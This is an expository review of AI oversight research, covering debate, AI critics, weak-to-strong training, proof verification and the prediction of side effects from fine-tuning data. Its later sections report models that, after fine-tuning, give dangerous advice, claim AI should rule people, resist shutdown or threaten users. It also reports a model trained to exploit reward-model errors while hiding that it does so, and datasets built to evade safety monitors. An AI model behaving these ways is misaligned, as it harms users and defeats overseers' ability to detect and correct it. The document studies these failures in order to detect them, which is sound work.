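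Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic, Bob, with the answer key to find out what was limiting its performance. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well. But even in mathematics, it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the weaker judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge voted too erratically or rarely changed its vote.

Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents in prover-estimator debate on reading tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions.

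## Experiments with divided tasks, AI critics and weaker supervisors

Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique helped a weak judge as much as a full debate did. Several other oversight methods also do not use two opponents. Some divide a task into smaller pieces for the overseer to judge, some give the overseer a model that points out flaws, and others train a strong model on labels that contain mistakes.

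### Summarising a book in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model to summarise novels with feedback from people who had not read them. A program cuts the book into sections and the model summarises each one. It then summarises those summaries, about a dozen at a time, until only one is left. If each round shortens the text tenfold, a 100,000-word novel becomes 10,000 words of summaries, then 1,000, then 100.

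The researchers trained the model on summaries written by people and on people's comparisons between pairs of the model's summaries. The raters checked each summary only against the text it directly summarized, which might itself consist of summaries. Wu and colleagues estimate that feedback from people who had to read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training, and rated summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average.

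Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single step, because mistakes from the lower levels accumulated. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A rater with the same passage could easily have made the same mistake. A model trained only on the first part of each book's tree did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, even though training on the upper levels might have taught the model to cope with such errors.

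The experiment shows that people can usefully supervise a task too long for them to check as a whole. They can also trace a doubtful claim in the final summary back to the original passage. But a fixed program split the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn to split tasks, which amplification requires.

### People working with an unreliable assistant

In a full sandwiching experiment, researchers revise the oversight method after experts grade the non-experts' results, then repeat the process. They want a method that works on the first attempt, since no expert will be available to grade a system that outperforms everyone.

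The simplified test that Bowman and colleagues ran gave these accuracies:

| Who answered | Specialised exams | Timed reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

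With the assistant's help, individuals closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exams and 63% on the reading task. The expert score for the exams is a guess, so the 55% figure is approximate.

Participants found ways to check the assistant's answers. They asked it whether each answer option was true or false, resetting the conversation each time so that an earlier mistake would not affect the next reply. For the reading task, they asked it for quotations and searched the story for them.

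However, they were overconfident. When the group's combined vote reached the highest confidence level, 99%, it was correct 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the reading task. This is a serious weakness, because an overseer without an answer key has to rely on confidence to decide which answers to accept. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers could not.

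### Critics trained on planted flaws

A critic model reports flaws without being asked, so a person doesn't have to think of the right questions, as they would when questioning an assistant. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models on people's written criticisms of short summaries. They then asked raters to find faults in other summaries, either unaided or with eight suggestions from the model.

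Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. Raters found 45% of these flaws with suggestions and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for the unaided raters, so the suggestions did not noticeably lead people to accept false criticisms.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether models report all the flaws they can detect. They compared how well a model could judge, yes or no, whether a text was flawed with how well it could write a criticism exposing the flaw. Larger models wrote better criticisms, but these did not clearly catch up with their yes-or-no judgements. The researchers conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express as criticism. An overseer who reads only the criticism would then miss that knowledge.

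In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied AI critics to code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They then compared several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train a critic called CriticGPT.

Planting the bugs helps in training critics because the contractor who inserted a bug can tell when a critique has missed it, even if other raters could not find the bug themselves. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critiques were good.

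Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also found many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more computing power in pretraining to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT.

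They also used the critic to check existing training data. It examined answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters reviewed answers rated flawless without seeing a critique, they rated only 6% as poorly. The critic was clearly useful, but the comparison exaggerates its effect on the reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had singled out.

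CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques included more real bugs but more invented ones too. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and changing the bonus for length when choosing among them, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. When people edited CriticGPT's drafts, the critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs.

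McAleese and colleagues did not train a new assistant on the improved reviews because that would have been too expensive. They assume that finding more bugs leads to a better model, but point out that a critic could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels. The code was mostly short, and they did not study bugs spread over many lines of a program.

### Written principles in place of raters

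In 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed Constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to make many of the judgements that human raters would otherwise make. In the first stage, the model answers a request, criticises its answer using a principle and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that better follows a principle. The developers use these choices as preference data for reinforcement learning.

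Overman and Bayati describe this as evidence that written principles can partly replace continuous human judgement. Using principles this way saves a great deal of labour, and people can read both the principles and a sample of the preference data. But the judgements are no better than the model that applies the principles. If a principle favours the more accurate answer and the model cannot tell which one is more accurate, its judgements will be as unreliable as those of an unqualified rater. A model trained on such judgements can also learn to exploit them, as the solver did in Google DeepMind's training run without a critic.

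### Marking each step

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is correct, so checking only the final answer would reward a method that usually fails, while step-by-step supervision would mark the crossing-out as a mistake.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark the individual steps of a model's solutions to mathematics problems, then trained a reward model to predict the marks. The reward model was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on whether the final answer was right. The marks also show where a solution went wrong.

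This success may not carry over to open-ended work. In mathematics, a competent reader can usually tell whether a step follows from the earlier ones. The steps in a business plan or a legal opinion depend more on judgement. The worst fault may also be an omission, which leaves no wrong step to mark. For example, a recommendation to take a medicine could be accurate in every sentence but fail to mention that it interacts with another drug the patient is taking.

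Expert reviewers can miss errors even in mathematics. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, re-examined 200 AI-written solutions that experts with doctoral-level training had marked step by step. The experts had approved every step in 42 of them, but five of those were invalid. Four contained a false step, and the fifth left out one direction of the proof, which took a full page in the official solution.

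### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization asks how good a strong model can become when its training labels come from a weaker one. Researchers train a small model on correct labels and have it label new questions, mistakes included. They train a larger model on these labels, then compare it with a copy trained on correct labels. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

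PGR = (*S*ᵥ − *W*) / (*S*꜀ − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak supervisor's accuracy, *S*ᵥ is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak labels, and *S*꜀ is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 78% and 90%, the strong model recovered 18 of a possible 30 points, and the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model only matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means training on the weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones.

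A model can outperform its supervisor if the supervisor's mistakes have no clear pattern, because the simplest rule that fits most of the labels may then be the correct one. If the supervisor makes the same kind of mistake every time, such as approving every long answer, the model can learn that mistake too. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, note that a weaker supervisor's labels may work by drawing out knowledge the model already has. The labels would then be less likely to work on tasks where the model lacks that knowledge.

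Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this experiment in 2023. Their strong models usually did better than the weak supervisors, but simple training on weak labels left them well short of how they performed when trained on correct labels. A high PGR on a research task is weak evidence that a method is ready for use, since the high-scoring method that Anthropic's agents found did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

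The measure also becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the supervisor scores 88% and the strong model could reach 90%, one extra point of accuracy adds 0.5 to the PGR. And calculating it requires correct labels, which are not available for the tasks that most need oversight.

A related approach is to train an evaluator on easy problems that people can grade, then use it on harder ones. This avoids teaching the evaluator the supervisor's mistakes, but it has to apply what it learned to problems unlike those it was trained on.

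### Specialists who can only rule answers out

For some questions, no single expert knows enough to give the correct label. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. Yin and colleagues show how to estimate a model's accuracy from many such partial judgements.

Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer falls within one specialist's field. The researchers send the question to a randomly chosen specialist, who says whether the answer from their field is correct. If it is, the question gets an ordinary label. If not, the specialist has ruled out one wrong answer. Because the specialist is chosen at random, every wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

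Let *q* be the share of these questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out answer. The estimate of its accuracy is then

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

Suppose there are four options and the model avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time. The formula gives an accuracy of 70%, because a model that is wrong on 30% of questions will pick the ruled-out answer in a third of those cases, or 10% of all questions.

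Such labels contain less information than ordinary ones, so it takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* of them to match the precision of one ordinary label. That is about 3.9 in this example, and about 12.4 with ten options and the same accuracy.

The formula also assumes that specialists never reject a correct answer. If they rejected 10% of the correct answers in their field, and their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, the estimate in the example would fall from 70% to about 64%. The correct answer must also be among the options, which rules out most open-ended work.

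The estimate measures how often the model is right but does not identify which of its answers are right. Yin and colleagues used it as the score in an automated search for better ways to organise AI agents, and they report that the resulting systems performed better.

### Saving reviewers' time without losing good solutions

When AI systems produce many candidate proofs and few are valid, experts can spend most of their time reading failures. A filter could reject the invalid ones first, but it might also reject a rare valid one. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of valid solutions the filter may reject and try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

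If *p* is the share of candidates that are valid, *r* the share of invalid ones rejected and *f* the share of valid ones rejected, the number of reviews needed per valid solution found is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

Suppose 1% of candidates are valid. Without a filter, experts read 100 candidates for each valid one. If the filter rejects 58% of the invalid candidates and 5% of the valid ones, experts read about 45 for each valid one.

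The method, OSVerify, separates finding errors from checking them. One model splits a solution in two, then splits each half again, and looks for errors in the whole and in each part. It can see the complete solution throughout, which reduces the risk of misreading a passage out of context. A second model, the validator, votes 16 times on whether each suspected error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if the validator classifies any one error as serious in enough of those votes.

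Nie and colleagues compared this with asking a model 16 times whether the whole solution was valid. They deliberately used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems beyond the verifier's own ability. With at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, the methods rejected these shares of invalid ones:

| Test set | Votes on whole solutions | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
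| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On Putnam100, OSVerify rejected about twice as many invalid solutions as the other method when both had the same computing budget, so more computation does not explain its advantage. Dividing solutions into parts also helped, though most of the benefit came from the first two rounds of splitting.

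The researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the test solutions themselves, so the 5% limit on rejecting valid solutions may not hold for new ones. In a more realistic trial, they set the threshold with 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. The 4% rate for valid solutions is within the limit, but with so few of them the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

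With stronger models, OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it examined. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after correction.

Training the validator required examples of serious and harmless errors. Every suspected error in a valid solution could count as harmless, but some suspected errors in an invalid solution may be false accusations. Nie and colleagues therefore audited the suspected errors in invalid solutions by having an untrained copy of the validator, with access to the reference answer, judge each one five times. They kept an error as a serious example only if the copy judged it serious at least three times.

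The validator rejected a larger share of invalid solutions when its training examples had been audited. The gains were 4.8 percentage points on Putnam100, 0.6 on Hard2Verify and 2.3 on FirstProof-Eval, or only about three, one and one more solutions respectively. The 0.6-point gain is within the variation between repeated samples of the validator's votes, and that variation does not include differences between training runs. An improvement is plausible because wrong labels should make a validator worse. But a model with the reference answers audited the examples, so the experiment does not show that people could get the same benefit by reading them.

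## Experiments in predicting behaviour by reading the data

A dataset audit can serve as oversight only if someone who reads the data can tell how a model trained on it will behave. Two discoveries in 2025 made this doubtful. In both, researchers trained a finished model further on a small dataset, a step called fine-tuning, and its behaviour changed in ways that had little to do with the subject of the data. Several groups have since tested how well people and AI models can predict such side effects.

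### Harmful behaviour from insecure code

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes and never mentioned them. When the researchers asked about other subjects, the model sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should rule over people. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

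An auditor who understood security could have found the holes and predicted that the model would write insecure code, but would have had little reason to expect bad answers on other topics.

The effect depends on why the user wants the code. In a second dataset, users explicitly asked for insecure code for educational purposes, such as teaching a class about security. *emergent misalignment and emergent alignment*, an online commentary on the experiment, says this change eliminated the effect, while *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) says it removed most of it. An auditor who only checked the code for security holes would have rejected both datasets, although the second was far less harmful. A plausible explanation is that the first dataset shows an assistant that secretly harms people who trust it, and the model learns to be that kind of assistant.

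Other controls support the view that the answers cause the harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) paired almost every harmful dataset with one that had the same requests and format but different answers. The control datasets produced almost no misalignment on average. However, training on secure code raised Ministral-3-14B's misalignment score by 0.275, while no other control raised a score by more than 0.090. Some of the harm that insecure code does to that model may therefore come from training on code of any kind.

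The effect also varies between models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a replication in which only 2 of 12 openly available models became misaligned consistently when the researchers repeated the training. Another study found misaligned answers well under 1% of the time. A prediction therefore has to account for the model as well as the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict its alignment afterwards.

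In some datasets, no single example has a flaw. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a 2026 podcast interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes a model trained on harmless facts about one person's tastes, such as a favourite composer. The facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify itself as him. Qureshi thinks that even a very thorough safety audit would have passed this data. An auditor who judged one example at a time probably would have passed it, but one who read the examples together and asked whom they described might have recognised Hitler.

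### Preferences passed on through numbers

The second discovery, subliminal learning, is even harder to predict by reading the data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the results so that only numbers remained, then fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

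In the original experiments, the effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate any of the other's outputs tends to make it more like the other in general. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between a Qwen model and an OLMo model. For example, after training on numbers from a Qwen teacher biased towards tigers, the OLMo student chose tigers 6.2% of the time, down from 11.3%.

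Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) searched for exceptions on a much larger scale in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained thousands of small students on numbers from biased teachers and compared them with control students that had learned from unbiased teachers. The second column of the table below gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did. The third gives the typical size of the effect among those students.

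| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually weak. It can occasionally be large, as with one student that gained 61 points even though its starting weights and data order differed from its teacher's. At least for models of this size, these results count against the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that shared starting weights are necessary.

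Researchers also disagree about what in the numbers carries the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites earlier work in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the effect. Tang and colleagues went further and replaced every number with one drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

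When frequencies carry the preference, an auditor could count the numbers and notice that the teacher's lists differ from an ordinary model's, but could not tell from the counts that the preference is for bears. To find that out, the auditor would have to question the teacher or train a student.

In another common training method, the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies only the probability it would give to each possible next word, which leaves an auditor even less to read. Tang and colleagues found that preferences pass through these probabilities too. The teacher had learned its preference from documents. When the relevant statements came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased but passed on much less of its preference. An auditor may therefore need to know which model produced or scored the data and how that model was trained.

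### Researchers guess the side effect

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions directly. The researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley and the research organisation Transluce, assembled 6,575 datasets meant to look like ordinary post-training data. Each contains about 150 requests and responses. Training on one makes a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, more likely, as a side effect, to show one of eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, condoning drunk driving and answering as if it were the nineteenth century.

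In one dataset, people ask how to use up a roast chicken or how to explain carrying the one when adding, and the assistant gives friendly, mostly sensible advice. A model trained on this dataset told someone who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could definitely drive home, but then advised them not to drive for 24 hours. Of its 80 test answers, 27 showed at least some sign of condoning drunk driving. Three AI auditors had read the dataset, and none had picked that behaviour.

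For the human test, 25 machine-learning researchers each read nine datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. One dataset was an attention check that openly displayed its behaviour. Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who failed it, which left 21 researchers and 168 predictions on 64 datasets. Participants first saw ten examples from each dataset and chose to open the rest in 35% of trials. They typically spent 2.6 minutes on each dataset.

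They chose a correct behaviour from eight options in 63% of trials. After the study, Ye and colleagues discovered that most of the datasets produce several of the behaviours, so they decided to accept any behaviour that a dataset produces. The average dataset produced about four of the eight, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, rather than the 12.5% expected with one correct answer.

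| | Any behaviour the dataset produces | Target behaviour only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers beat chance by 13 points on the first measure and 8 on the second. The 95% confidence intervals are about 14 points wide, so the researchers probably have some ability to predict side effects, but not much. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, and they called most of their answers educated guesses.

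Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on the first measure comes from one answer. When the model missed the target behaviour, it usually predicted resistance to shutdown, which 67% of the datasets produce. That answer accounts for 44 of the 56 extra predictions that counted as correct under the more generous rule. Someone who gave it every time without reading the data would have scored at least 67%, better than the human researchers. The score on target behaviours is therefore a fairer measure of skill, and the model's lead there is still large.

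The original model often answers questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. Ye and colleagues think fine-tuning makes it more willing to engage with these questions, which may be why resistance to shutdown is so common. They later found that ordinary training data is enough to raise some of the behaviours above the original model's rate. An auditor could predict such effects from experience with fine-tuning, without finding any clue in the dataset.

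The test was also easier than a real audit, because everyone knew that each dataset had a side effect and saw a list containing the right answer. Ye and colleagues did not let the AI auditors answer "none of the above", because the auditors had chosen it too often in an early trial. In a harder version, Claude Opus 4.8 read each complete dataset and named up to four side effects without seeing a list. One of its guesses fully matched the target behaviour for 19% of the datasets and partly matched it for another 37%. For another 19%, none of its guesses matched at all.

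Larger models were not reliably better at this task. The datasets that looked most like real training data were the hardest for people, who beat chance by 7 points on the most natural third and by 22 points on the least natural. People and models tended to struggle with the same datasets. The researchers beat chance by 24 points on datasets where all three AI auditors had found the target behaviour, but by only 5 points where none had.

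### Side effects in other models

Reading the data can predict side effects only if they don't depend entirely on the model, so Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models from the Qwen and Llama families on each dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the target behaviour became significantly more common in all five. More than 90% of the datasets had this effect on the Llama models, and 82% had it on a Qwen model eight times the size of the original.

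The effects that auditors found hardest to predict were also less likely to appear in all five models. Datasets whose behaviour the AI auditors had identified affected all five 84% of the time, compared with 53% for those every auditor had missed. The rate also varied by behaviour, from 85% for the nineteenth-century persona to 55% for condoning drunk driving. These figures compare each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, so for some behaviours they may include increases that ordinary data would also have caused.

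Some effects did not reappear even when Ye and colleagues retrained the original model on 540 datasets from a later, larger version of the collection. The target behaviour exceeded the original model's rate in 75% of cases, and 66% also passed a stricter comparison with models trained on ordinary data. Most of the effects that failed to reappear had been weak the first time. Some of an auditor's apparent errors may therefore come from random variation in training, which no one could have predicted by reading the data.

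Developers do encounter surprises outside the laboratory. For example, Ye and colleagues mention a dataset on business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. But they built their own datasets to be hard to predict, and those datasets are small and synthetic. The results show that expert readers can miss side effects, but not how often normal training data causes them.

### Forecasting whether a problem will appear

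A developer considering a dataset usually does not know whether it has a side effect. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this harder problem in *Alignment Forecasting*. A forecaster reads a dataset, a description of a model and the definition of a failure such as deception or flattery. It then estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure significantly more common, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would.

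The benchmark has over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Some datasets contain only flawed answers from one field, written to evade a safety monitor. Some are harmless, and others mix flawed examples into real post-training data at rates of 10%, 25% or 50%. Chen and colleagues found the correct forecasts by fine-tuning the models and giving them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of failure, with one misaligned option per question.

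They scored forecasters by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared above one where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Leading AI models that read 100 examples and answered directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did well in the human study, was right 48.8% of the time on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. This suggests that choosing among side effects when one is known to exist is much easier than saying whether a particular effect will occur.

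Chen and colleagues improved on this by splitting the prediction into parts. An AI auditor can search all 1,000 examples in a dataset and typically reads 100 to 200 of them, then writes a short report on harmful patterns and how common they are. A second step uses the report to rate how consistently the data push a model towards the failure being predicted, and how strongly they push it towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often that kind of failure appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

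The formula was fitted to data from 12 weaker models and tested on five stronger ones, using datasets it had not seen. It reached an AUROC of 0.801 and was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test. Its probabilities were also fairly accurate, with a Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) of 0.134. The failure appeared in about 22% of the test cases, and always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers and made the forecast itself, it ranked cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than the score for always forecasting 22%.

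The formula relied almost entirely on the rating for misbehaviour of any kind. That rating also correlated at 0.79 with the number of different failures that appeared after training. Reading the data therefore seems better for judging whether a dataset is generally harmful than for predicting which particular harm will follow. This fits the findings on emergent misalignment, but reading is less helpful for datasets like those of Ye and colleagues, where a reader may see nothing wrong.

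The forecasts may also help developers decide which examples to remove. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a real post-training dataset. The examples had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. They used the forecasts to guide an AI model that deleted suspect examples, then fine-tuned four models on the rest. On the multiple-choice test, this method added the least misalignment for three of the models. For the fourth, it tied with a classifier that had no forecasts. However, results were mixed when the method was compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In simulated conversations with one of the models, the misalignment score rose by 0.09 with forecast-based deletion and by 0.13 with no deletion, and the error bars overlapped.

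All of these experiments used fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and none covered pretraining or reinforcement learning. A model's choices on a multiple-choice test may also differ from what it does in conversation.

### Reading the data and questioning the model

AI companies that let customers fine-tune models on their own datasets can examine both the dataset and the resulting model before anyone uses the model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 that does this and gives each fine-tuning request a risk score from 0 to 10.

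The agent can read the dataset one example at a time or request a summary of the whole dataset. It can question the model from before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers. It can also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, adapt that test to what it has found in the data, and write Python programs. Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight models with harmful fine-tuning and five without, auditing each model 20 times.

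The table shows how many audits of harmful models the agent flagged at thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1% or 5% of audits of harmless models.

| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard test | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Dataset | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Questions and dataset | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
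| Questions, dataset and summary | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Questions, dataset and adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Questions, dataset, summary and adapted test | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and Python | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Reading the dataset was far more useful than questioning the models without it. Harmful models often looked safe when the agent asked ordinary questions, and the data helped the agent work out what to ask instead. An auditor who uses a dataset this way only needs to form a suspicion from the data and can then test it on the model, without having to forecast the model's behaviour.

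An auditor who opens examples one at a time will probably miss rare harmful ones. Egler and colleagues therefore have other models summarise the whole dataset in chunks and then summarise the summaries, as Wu and colleagues did with novels. Detection at the 1% false-alarm rate rose from 20.3% to 43.7% when the auditor received this summary in addition to the dataset and questions. The summary can still leave out a pattern that isn't obvious in any single chunk.

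The detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate are unreliable because only 100 audits were of harmless models, so 1% is a single audit and one unusually high score can move the threshold. That may be why the agent detected 4.2% without Python and 56.2% with it, although the two sets of tools performed almost identically at a 5% false-alarm rate. By AUROC, the dataset alone did better than all the tools together. More tools gave the agent more evidence against harmful models, but also raised the scores of some harmless ones. Some of those false alarms may have had a basis, since well-intentioned fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

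If 10 of a company's 10,000 fine-tuning requests were harmful, an agent with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag five or six of the harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones. A person could review that many, but about half of the harmful requests would get through.

### The auditing game

Egler and colleagues based their agent on an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. In that experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that score AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know about this objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models for testing audit methods, reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

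The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The training data contained invented documents describing the errors the model had learned to exploit, so a team that searched for the right subject could trace the objective to its source. Teams also talked to the model and used tools to examine its internals, which could help them decide what to search for.

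Access to the data clearly helped, but the game did not measure how much. Every team had either both the data and the weights or neither, and four teams are too few for a precise comparison. Because the model had a hidden objective, the experiment gave no information about false alarms. The same people also cannot play again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* notes that researchers have since replaced the teams with AI agents, which can repeat the investigation as often as needed.

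## Experiments that measure a dataset through a model

Readers often miss a dataset's side effects because the text contains few signs of them. An auditor with access to a model's internals can also look at how the model responds to the text. As a model processes a document, each of its layers turns every word or piece of a word into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations or hidden states. These reflect both the text's plain meaning and the model's associations with it. For example, a model may very slightly associate pandas with a list of three-digit numbers that means nothing to a person.

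Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, found such associations in bland training examples, such as a request for a rhyme scheme with the answer "AAB". Models instructed to love a particular animal, place or politician wrote the examples, and people and AI models removed anything that seemed related to the favourite. The researchers translated the activations in each layer into probabilities for the next word. Near the start of the text, the data biased towards New York City made its name no more probable than ordinary data did, but further into the text it made the name more probable. GPT-4o found nothing when it read the datasets, even though its instructions explained subliminal learning.

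An association in the activations does not show that the model will learn anything from the data, because training changes a model only where its predictions differ from the data. If a model already writes politely, its activations will reflect the politeness of a collection of polite letters, but training on the letters will hardly change how it writes. A useful measurement therefore has to distinguish the traits present in the data from the changes that training on the data would cause.

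### Adding a dataset's average to the model

Wang and colleagues' own method imitates the effect of training without changing any weights:

1. The untrained model reads each example, and the auditor records the activations at the last word or piece of a word.
2. The auditor averages these over the dataset, separately for each layer.
3. The auditor adds a multiple of the average to the model's activations while it answers test questions.
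4. The share of answers that show the behaviour is the prediction.

If *h*ᵢ is the recorded activation for example *i* and *a* is the model's activation during a test question, the altered activation is

*a*′ = *a* + *α* · (1/*n*) Σ *h*ᵢ

where *n* is the number of examples and *α* is the multiplier. To test for a bias, the researchers asked the model for its favourite animal, leader or place. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

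| Bias in the data | Before training | After training | Predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in three cases out of four, but the size of its predictions means little. The researchers tried multipliers from 0 to 8 and used the best result. An appendix describes the choice as the largest multiplier at which the model still wrote coherently. If so, the size of a prediction partly reflects how large the multiplier could get before the model became incoherent. The predictions for pandas and Reagan in this model, and for pandas in the larger Qwen2.5-32B, all fell between 22% and 26%, while the true figures were 30%, 98% and 63% respectively, so the close match for pandas in the table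 is probably luck.

The failure on New York is more informative because training on ordinary data also cut the model's preference for the city, from 75.8% to 0.8%. Most of the fall therefore came from fine-tuning itself, and the biased data left the preference slightly higher than the ordinary data did. The average may have captured the bias correctly and still given the wrong forecast, because it contains no information about what fine-tuning does regardless of the bias.

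All the examples in the biased datasets carried the bias, which made the test easier. Four examples were enough to predict that the preference for Reagan would rise. If only 1% of a dataset carried the bias, the bias would contribute about a hundredth as much to the average. An auditor could not compensate with a multiplier of 100, because in the Reagan tests the model began to produce nonsense at about 3. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixed data would be harder and leave it to future work.

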